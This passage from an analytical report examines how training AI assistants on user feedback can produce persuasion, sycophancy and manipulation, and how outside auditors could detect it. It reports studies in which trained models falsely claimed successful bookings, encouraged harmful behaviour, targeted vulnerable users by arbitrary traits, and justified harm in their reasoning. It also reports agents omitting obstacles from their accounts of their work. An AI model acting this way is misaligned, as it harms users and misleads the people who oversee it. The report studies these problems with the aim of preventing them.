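The formal models assume that a system can change its users, and experiments give some idea of how much. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with language models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

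The difference may come from the amount of material people received as well as the assistant's ability to answer objections. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so they contained far more material than a short message. A later experiment suggests that quantity matters a great deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models were 4.6 points more persuasive than champion debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching.

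The number of factual claims predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the share of a speaker's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that one had learned a lot. That counts against asking users whether they learned something and training on the answer, since a response full of confident errors could score well.

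Developers can train for persuasion directly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change the listener's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open Llama models but only about 0.6 points for commercial models. No company has described using such a reward, and changing users' opinions is a different target from winning their approval. But the result shows that if someone measures belief change, a system can optimize it much as it optimizes heart reactions.

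Memory has increased persuasion less than many people feared. Giving the models personal information about the listener added 0.4 points on average. Memory seems to have a larger effect on agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Inserting a conversation with another person also raised it, while inserting a long, unrelated analytical text lowered it slightly. So far, an assistant with information about its user seems more likely to agree with them inappropriately than to persuade them, though flattering people's existing opinions can also change those opinions by making people more certain of them.

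All of these persuasion experiments paid people to engage with an argument. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited 3,160 people to use it, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument, given to a different group at the end of the study, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

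This was partly because the subject seldom arose. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it do so. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is also a weak argument. The estimated effect on participants who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068, and those whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to mention basic income shifted no more than the rest, so lack of opportunity can't explain everything.

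People with the secretly instructed chatbot were more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations, and less willing to keep using it, by 0.11. This gives some support to the hope that manipulation drives users away in the long run. But the number of messages they sent did not fall detectably, so a company that counted only messages during those eight weeks would have missed these reactions.

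The experiment is less informative about assistants trained on user feedback, because its chatbot argued against what people already believed. Training on approval is more likely to discourage such arguments. Velez and colleagues used a reward model that predicts what users prefer to score the openings of some of these conversations. Replies that persuaded subtly scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than replies that argued openly. A developer who trained on such scores would probably get an assistant that rarely argues openly with users.

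Feeds and chatbots change attitudes by comparable amounts. Covert persuasion by chatbot had an effect of 0.034, close to the 0.03 by which partisan hostility fell in Stray and colleagues' trial of re-ranked feeds. The match is partly a coincidence, since the outcomes and lengths of time differ, but it is hard to maintain that a feed merely reflects what people want while an assistant shapes it. The evidence on feeds is also unclear. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), in its survey of research on echo chambers, cites randomized trials that found recommendations entrenched people's opinions, others that did not, and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion.

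### Learning to prefer the assistant

A shift in whom people want to talk to could do much more for an assistant's retention than a shift in political opinion, which does little. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text chat, regardless of preference. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

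Most of that 25-point gap came from the human conversations. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had initially asked for one, and that share barely rose afterward. Among those assigned to talk to a stranger, the share choosing the AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%, so the conversation made people more willing to talk to a stranger again. An assistant that is always available may therefore change preferences mainly by replacing conversations that would have changed them in the other direction.

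The longer-term evidence is more worrying. Shi and colleagues also used data from Fang and colleagues' four-week ChatGPT trial. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. People may never notice such a change or consider it harmful.

### Training a model on simulated users

For ethical reasons, nobody has deliberately trained an assistant on the ratings of vulnerable people to see what it learns. The nearest evidence is a simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which simulated users scored each reply from 1 to 10. After every round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as though they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. The roughly 128,000 conversation openings covered four settings.

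| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a wish to drink, gamble, steal and so on | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Bookings | Hearing that all was well | To report false successes or raise doubts about the trip |
| Advice on a risky step | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the dangers |
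| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

When the model learned to target the vulnerable 2% of users, it could use hints of gullibility in their profiles. In a follow-up, the researchers removed those hints and made favourite colour the only difference between the profiles. The model soon learned to treat users badly if they liked red and well if they liked blue.

When the opening messages gave no clue, the model had to work out during the conversation whom it was talking to, and it made many more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. These follow-ups show that removing words like "gullible" from an assistant's memory would not be enough to prevent this. However, they used equal numbers of both kinds of user, so they don't show that a model could find a 2% minority from such faint clues.

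Learning from users also differs from learning from paid raters because it allows targeting. A model normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that most raters share. With a user, it can use the conversation to identify and exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

Adding safety examples did little good, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also tried four ways of using GPT-4o-mini to remove bad conversations before training. In the booking task, they showed it the failed bookings and told it that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. GPT-4o-mini caught the false reports, but the model being trained learned to talk people out of booking instead. In the therapy setting, the filter removed the blatant cases, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that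 got through.

When Williams and colleagues let the trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A company that checks its assistant's reasoning for bad intentions might therefore find none, even when its advice is harmful.

There are good reasons not to treat these results as a forecast. Small language models simulated the users and, in most settings, also judged how harmful the replies were. The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users who took a risky step always enjoyed it. The trained model had 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, became harmful in the same way, but a much stronger model might resist such training better or exploit it more skilfully.

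The experiment is also limited because no simulated user's preferences changed. The model exploited weaknesses the users already had, within one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues distinguish this "feedback gaming" from deeper, more lasting changes in what people value. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and harm did not increase much. The slow preference shift in the weekend example therefore remains a theoretical concern. The trials of people support it, but no one has demonstrated it directly in a trained assistant.

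### Loops between many users and one model

If an assistant changes what people think and its developer then trains it on what they say, the assistant can end up learning from its own influence. Qiu and colleagues model this as counting the same evidence twice. A user tells an assistant about a hunch, the assistant learns it in training, and it later repeats the hunch to the user, who takes this as independent support. The user then states the hunch more confidently, and the assistant learns from that added confidence in the next round of training.

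In their model, one assistant gives weight λ₁ to each user's opinion and each user gives weight λ₂ to the assistant's. With n users, the group settles on a false belief if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and otherwise finds the truth. A hundred users and weights of 0.05 give 0.25, which is safe. Raising both weights to 0.2 gives 4, and everyone becomes certain of something wrong.

Taken literally, the formula overstates the danger for any assistant with a hundred million users, because the weight an assistant gives to one person's opinion surely shrinks as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking and sources of knowledge outside the loop counteract the danger. Still, the danger depends on the product of the two weights, so a developer can reduce it by having the assistant learn less from users' opinions, even if users trust the assistant as much as before.

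Evidence from real use is suggestive at best. In a large public collection of conversations with GPT models, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose. A new version may also attract different people or suit different tasks, so the drops don't prove that the models narrowed anybody's thinking.

Something similar may happen when one person uses the same chatbot for a long time. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) proposes that people learn which phrasings work on a chatbot while the chatbot adapts to those phrasings, so routines form and "over time the field narrows". Nobody has yet measured how strong this loop is.

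Feedback loops can also make assistants diverge. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. The two models then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. Real audiences are much less sorted, so these figures show what could happen at an extreme.

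Mixing the feedback largely prevented the split. When both models in a pair learned from the whole population instead of their own audiences, disagreement fell from 31.9% to 3.8%, although the researchers tried this only once, on one very small model. Competing companies are unlikely to share their users' ratings, but each could weight its own to resemble the general public's. Even then, an assistant that is balanced on average could still tell each side what it wants to hear. After training on balanced feedback labelled by party, one model gave self-described Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions.

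Feeds have always ranked posts separately for each person, while most assistants have so far learned one set of behaviors from all their users together. This difference will shrink as assistants remember more about individual users.

### When the assistant does the work

When a user delegates a task instead of asking for advice, a program can often check the outcome, such as whether a reservation was made or code works. A label based on such a check resists both flattery and preference shift, because changing what the user wants doesn't change the result.

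Coding tools provide labels of varying quality. A programmer who accepts a suggested edit is approving it, often after a quick glance. Cursor's test of Composer measured whether edits stayed in the code, which is more informative but can only be observed after a delay.

An invented example shows how much the delay can matter. Suppose 20 of every 100 edits contain a hidden fault, and programmers accept 90% of the sound edits and 85% of the faulty ones. They accept 72 sound edits and 17 faulty ones, so 19% of accepted edits are faulty, barely below the original 20%. If they later remove 60% of the accepted faulty edits and 10% of the accepted sound ones, the faulty share falls to 9.5%. Rewarding edits that survive would give the model a much better signal of quality, though nearly one in ten rewards would still go to a faulty edit.

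Hidden failures cause more trouble when the agent itself reports how the task went. Suppose success earns 1 point and an honest report of failure earns h. A false claim of success also earns 1 if nobody notices, but costs L points if somebody does, which happens with probability q. Lying then pays on average when

(1 − q) − q × L > h, or q < (1 − h) / (1 + L)

| Reward for admitting failure | Penalty for a discovered lie | How often checks must catch lies to stop them paying |
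|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | Every time |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 5% |

The top row describes users who give the same thumbs-down to an admitted failure as to a lie they have caught. The simulated travellers who disliked hearing about booking errors rated in much the same way. With such ratings, lying about a failure raises the assistant's expected score unless the checks catch every lie. A developer can fix that more easily by changing the scores than by inspecting everything.

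An agent can also exploit lenient scoring, as Composer did when invalid tool calls went unpenalized. To prevent this, an honest failure should score at least as well as not trying.

Checking the outcome wouldn't have been enough in the booking simulation. The tool never worked, so neither an honest agent nor a lying one could have made a reservation, and both would have received the same score. To tell them apart, the developer would also have to compare the agent's report with the tool's log. Even that wouldn't help if an agent persuaded the traveller to stay at home, because there would be no failed booking or false statement to find. The developer would then have to judge whether the traveller had good reason to change their mind, which raises the same difficulties as judging a conversation.

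In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in two tests its new models more often than GPT-6 Astra failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. User feedback is only one possible cause, since any reward for work that looks finished would favour leaving out such obstacles. A user who doesn't know about the missing file may well rate the result highly, so thumbs-ups are a poor way to find the problem.

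In a long task, a single label covers many decisions. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a job and one of them deletes a file that no test covers, the job passes and training makes all 200 actions more likely, including the deletion. A feed rarely has this problem, because a click or a skip usually refers to one post. Developers can add checks for damage they have thought of, such as deleted files or messages sent without permission, but the outcome label still misses any damage they didn't check for.

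The agent usually also writes the summary that a busy person uses to judge its work. Listeners in the persuasion experiments could barely tell true claims from false ones, and someone reading a confident summary of 200 actions they didn't see is in no better position. If a developer wants to train on people's ratings of delegated work, it should show those people a record of what changed, without the agent's summary, and give them enough time to check it.

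## What outside auditors could check

Most of what the public knows about training assistants on user feedback comes from the companies that did it or their employees. OpenAI explained how it had trained the April 2025 version of GPT-4o only after withdrawing it. Outside auditors could check what the companies report and look for problems the companies have missed. Auditors of feeds have used test accounts, data donated by users, and companies' internal records.

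### How outsiders have audited feeds

Researchers can create test accounts with chosen interests and viewing habits, then record what the platform shows them. During Germany's federal election in February 2025, ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, operated TikTok accounts by hand to see whether the app gave some political content more exposure. Because researchers know exactly what each account has done, they can change one thing and compare the feeds. But Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, warn that small choices, such as the length of a session, can change the conclusions. They also cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented, the stated reason was that the user had commented on similar videos.

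Donated data come from real people, who send researchers a copy of their records or install a browser extension that collects what they see. AlgorithmWatch's *Risky business* describes such a project with TikTok users as a kind of adversarial audit, because it needs no cooperation from the company. The main weakness of donated data is that the donors are volunteers. Clément Henin, a researcher quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems*, says that only auditing enthusiasts will install the extensions.

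Auditors with access to internal records can find out why a feed behaves as it does, but access alone doesn't make an audit thorough. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares the first European audits of six companies' recommender systems. Google's auditor changed the options on YouTube and confirmed that the recommendations changed too. Facebook's auditor mostly questioned managers, read documentation and looked at one sample change. X's auditor cut back its planned tests because the experts it needed were unavailable.

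Several companies also supplied the definitions that auditors used to judge them. European law requires that users be able to change their recommender settings "directly and easily". Pinterest defined this as a pop-up on its home page, followed by a setting two clicks away. That described what Pinterest had already built, so the company could hardly fail an audit against it.

The EU's Digital Services Act, the law behind these audits, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors and to users' well-being, pay for an independent audit every year, and give approved researchers access to data. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine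 on 31 August 2026, the first such designation for an AI chatbot. OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027, and the first audit report is due within a year of that under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for audits. Nobody outside the Commission yet knows how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI may have to assess ordinary chat as a "related system" of its search function. The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the law would cover a request to name local election candidates but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for.

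### Test accounts without a past

An assistant is in some ways easier to test than a feed. An auditor can ask the same question from two accounts whose users claim opposite opinions, and any consistent difference in the answers is a sign that the assistant adapts its views to its audience.

Auditors need many conversations to detect rare harms. If an auditor holds n conversations and finds no harmful reply, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. With three thousand clean conversations, that bound is 0.1%, which still allows up to a million harmful replies in every billion. The bound applies only to users who resemble the test accounts.

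An assistant has memories of its long-standing users but none for a new account. Models agree inappropriately more often when they have a profile of the user, so tests with new accounts may well understate the problem. An auditor could ask volunteers to copy their stored memories into test accounts, then ask the assistant the same questions with and without those memories. This would isolate the effect of the memories, but it would miss any change in the volunteers themselves over months of use.

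Another difficulty is that assistants can change between tests. The flattering version of GPT-4o lasted about four days, so an auditor who tested ChatGPT once a month would probably have missed it. Cursor can replace its coding model every five hours. Auditors therefore need to test continuously. They also need to record which version gave each answer, which they can do only if the company labels its versions.

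Testers often use a developer interface for speed, since it lets a program send questions straight to the model. The consumer app may add its own instructions, memory, web search and filters. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a dispute about this difference. In an October test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and for Anthropic's Claude the figure was about one in three. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web version.

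An auditor could settle such a dispute by sending the same questions through both routes. If the true error rates were 33% and 23%, about 320 questions on each route would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company could make this easier by giving auditors consumer accounts that they are allowed to automate.

### Donated conversations

Donated chats would supply the long histories that test accounts lack, and the BITE extension has already collected people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But chats are more private than donated feeds, which consist largely of posts that other people chose to publish. A chat may contain the donor's medical worries, a draft resignation letter and the secrets of a friend who has not agreed to the donation. Removing names helps only a little, because a distinctive story can still identify someone. Removing the story as well may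 leave the auditor unable to judge whether the advice was sycophantic.

Privacy also affects who donates. Suppose 1% of users depend heavily on an assistant. If 10% of other users donate their chats but only 2% of dependent users do, dependent users will make up just 0.2% of donors. If dependent users are instead eager to donate and 20% of them do, their share will be 2%, a tenfold difference from the same population. Inviting a random sample of users and reporting how many refused would at least show how serious the problem might be.

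Keeping the conversations on the donor's device would reduce the intrusion. A program there could check for a pattern, such as the assistant endorsing a delusion, and send back only yes or no. For more protection, the program could give the true answer with 50% probability and otherwise answer yes or no with equal probability. A single answer would then reveal little about the donor. If the pattern is present for 2% of donors, about 26% of the answers will be yes (1% from true answers and 25% from random ones), and the auditor can work backwards to estimate the 2%.

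This method is less precise than collecting truthful answers. To measure a 2% rate equally well, the auditor needs about 39 times as many donors. Because nobody can read the conversations behind the count, the method suits patterns that software already recognizes reliably and is poor for discovering new ones.

European law gives researchers some rights to data without relying on data donations from users, and these rights have been enforceable against platforms. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) reports that X was fined €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access to data. Once ChatGPT's duties begin, researchers without special approval will have a right to whatever data is publicly accessible on its interface. On a social network, that includes millions of posts, but most conversations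 with an assistant are private, so researchers who want to study them will generally need approval for access to internal data.

### The records behind a model

Test accounts and donated chats can reveal that an assistant flatters people, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A company might need to change the reward, the way it chooses releases, or the conversations that its models imitate. To tell these apart, an auditor would need records such as these:

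| Record | What an auditor could work out |
|---|---|
| Every source of reward, with its weight and typical scores | How often user signals decide which reply wins |
| The origin of training examples and of the base policy | Whether habits learned from user signals passed from older models to newer ones |
| Results for all candidate versions, including rejected ones | Whether the company was in effect selecting for retention |
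| The list of launch tests, with pass marks and staff objections | Which promised behaviours nobody tested, and which warnings managers overruled |
| Holdout results, including surveys | Whether harm builds up slowly |
| Outcomes for heavy users, minors and people in distress | Whether a good average hides a group that fares badly |
| Changes to system prompts and memory | Whether behaviour changed without new training |
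| Complaints and reports of harm | How quickly the company noticed and what it did |

Auditors in Europe can already demand much of this from the companies they examine. The European Commission's rules entitle them to access the necessary data, staff, premises and test environments. The rules also mention chat functions built on large language models as something auditors may have to assess, and call for sampling from the different groups of users that personalization creates. Such sampling could help auditors detect when an assistant treats a small minority of users badly.

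An auditor who knows only the weights can misjudge how much user feedback matters. Suppose a company's main reward has 90% of the weight and user feedback has 10%. If two replies typically differ by 1 point on the main reward and by 20 points on user feedback, the main reward contributes a difference of 0.9 and feedback a difference of 2, so feedback usually determines which reply gets the higher total score.

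A better check would be to take 10,000 pairs of replies and calculate each reply's total reward with and without the user-feedback signal. If the higher-scoring reply changes in 1,200 pairs, user feedback decides 12% of the comparisons. Auditors could then read a sample of those pairs to see what kinds of reply the feedback rewards. The check requires no new training, but it would not detect flattery that the main reward also favours, or the effect of using retention to choose which model to launch.

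### What an auditor could have found before the GPT-4o launch

In April 2025, the easiest useful check would have been to compare OpenAI's Model Spec with its list of launch tests. In the spec, OpenAI instructed its models not to be sycophantic, but none of the listed tests checked for sycophancy. An auditor could have noticed this gap months before OpenAI trained the faulty update. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance and how models mirror users, but it had not made their work part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

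The reward records would have shown that thumbs ratings had been added and the main reward weakened, which would have given auditors a reason to look more closely. Auditors could then have recalculated which replies won, leaving out the thumbs ratings, to find replies that had won because users liked them. Someone reading those replies might have recognized the flattery.

The A/B results would have misled an auditor, because users liked the new version. Staff objections were more informative. An auditor who saw those objections, and saw that none of the tests covered sycophancy, would have had good grounds to recommend a delay. A holdout could not have revealed the long-term effects of a model that nobody had used for long, though it might have shown a gradual change over the earlier updates.

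Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former chief technologists and science advisers at US government agencies, lists questions still open in July 2025, including who authorized the update, what score it needed on each test, and what internal reports of sycophantic behaviour existed. By then, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

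A yearly audit would probably have examined all this after the damage was done. OpenAI was making about five major updates a year, and few companies would wait for an auditor before each one. It would be more practical for the company to run an agreed set of tests before every launch, then save the model and the results, along with any objections from staff and the managers' replies. The auditor would choose some launches at random and repeat the tests on the saved models.

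### Tests for sycophancy and manipulation

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, sort existing sycophancy tests into five kinds.

| Method | What the tester does | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed identity | Describes the user's background or views and checks whether answers shift | Some adaptation to the user is helpful |
| "Are you sure?" | Questions an answer to see whether the model abandons it | General unreliability looks the same as flattery |
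| Misleading words | Puts false hints in the question | Real users seldom write this way |
| Misleading descriptions of images | Pairs a picture with a false statement | Failure may have several causes |
| AI judge | Has another model grade the replies | The judge has biases of its own |

Scores on the "Are you sure?" test can mislead. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When the tester expresses doubt, the model abandons 20 correct answers and corrects 15 wrong ones, leaving 75 correct. A second model also starts with 80 and never changes its answers. If the tester counts only abandoned correct answers, the second model gets a perfect score, even though it kept all 20 of its mistakes. A fair test would include both correct and incorrect objections and reward the model for telling them apart.

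Naveed and Fain's experiments showed that instructions also matter, so a score from a test run without the consumer product's instructions may not reflect well what its users see. Batzner and colleagues write that tests define sycophancy in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. None of the tests they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. An auditor could ask a panel to judge a sample of replies, but the panel should read other users' conversations because people often fail to notice flattery directed at themselves.

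To test for manipulation, an auditor needs a situation in which the assistant has something to lose by being honest. An auditor can say goodbye to a companion app and see whether it tries to prolong the conversation. To test an agent, the auditor can hide a file or break a booking tool, then check whether the agent reports the failure. OpenAI found in its tests that its GPT-6.2 models failed to mention such obstacles, but it tested only the obstacles it thought to create.

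Manipulation aimed at a few people is harder to find. Standard tests missed it in simulations by Williams and colleagues, where the model could learn to choose its targets by a trait as arbitrary as their favourite colour. An auditor could test all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no traits in a user's profile and still omit the trait the model uses. Sampling real profiles from the company's records would be more likely to include it, because the auditor wouldn't have to guess the trait in advance.

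Another weakness of public tests is that developers can train models on them. Georgetown Law lists two public collections of sycophancy questions. These are convenient for comparing companies, but an auditor should also write new questions and keep them secret.

### What American officials have asked for

In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about these harms, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the companion app Replika among the recipients. The attorneys general asked companies to run safety tests, set up procedures for recalling faulty models, and name executives responsible for sycophantic and delusional outputs. They also asked for independent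 third-party audits, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025). Storyboard18 reports that they wanted third parties, such as academic and civil society groups, to be able to test models before release without retaliation and publish their findings without the company's approval.

This would address the timing problem better than the European audits do. An outside group could run a prepared set of questions quickly, so it could reasonably test five major updates a year, though not a product that changes every few hours. But a letter creates no new legal duty. The attorneys general warned that companies might already be breaking existing laws, including some that protect children, and could try to enforce those laws in court.

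Illinois has since passed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law resembles California's SB 53, which mainly concerns catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills dozens of people. If the Illinois audits have the same scope, they will probably not cover an assistant that flatters its users or makes them dependent. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, quoted by The Next Web, sees a similar gap in the guidance for the EU's AI Act.

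### Cost, secrecy and independence

Reading documents and running prepared questions take few resources compared with training a model. Recalculating rewards without user signals takes slightly more. Training a second model without those signals takes far more, so an auditor might ask for it only if the other checks suggest that user signals have a strong influence.

Companies have some good reasons to keep their training methods secret, but the risk of manipulation by outsiders is a weaker reason for assistants than for feeds. If a social network publishes its exact ranking weights, spammers can write posts to suit them. Outsiders don't write an assistant's replies, so they have much less opportunity to exploit its reward weights. Competitors could still copy the training methods if they were published. To prevent this, an auditor can examine the weights in confidence and publish only a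 finding, such as the share of comparisons that user feedback decided.

The Digital Services Act allows companies to remove confidential information from published reports, and they can remove too much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that TikTok's definition of "easily accessible" was redacted from the public version of its audit, so readers could see the auditor's conclusion but not the standard behind it. Companies should at least have to publish the standards they are audited against.

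To protect users' privacy, the company could run the auditor's software on its own computers and return only the counts. The auditor would then need a way to check that the company had included every relevant conversation. It could use test accounts to secretly plant conversations that the software should flag. If the auditor plants 100 and the company leaves out 5% of such conversations, the chance that all 100 appear in the results is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This works only if the company can't recognize the planted conversations.

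Independence is the hardest condition to guarantee because the company chooses and pays its auditor. The act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars a firm that has sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, forbids fees that depend on the result, and limits a firm to ten consecutive years. A firm in its first year still has a strong reason to avoid a harsh report, because it may hope for nine more years of fees. Solarova and colleagues mention auditor rotation, public funding, and adversarial audits as alternatives that have received too little attention.

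Publicly funded auditors would not depend on the company's money, but they would still need people who understand reward models, many of whom probably work for AI companies or hope to. A regulator could reduce this problem by having a paid firm verify the internal records while academics with no contract run their own tests on the consumer product. If the firm reported no problems and the academics kept finding flattery, the regulator would know to investigate the discrepancy.
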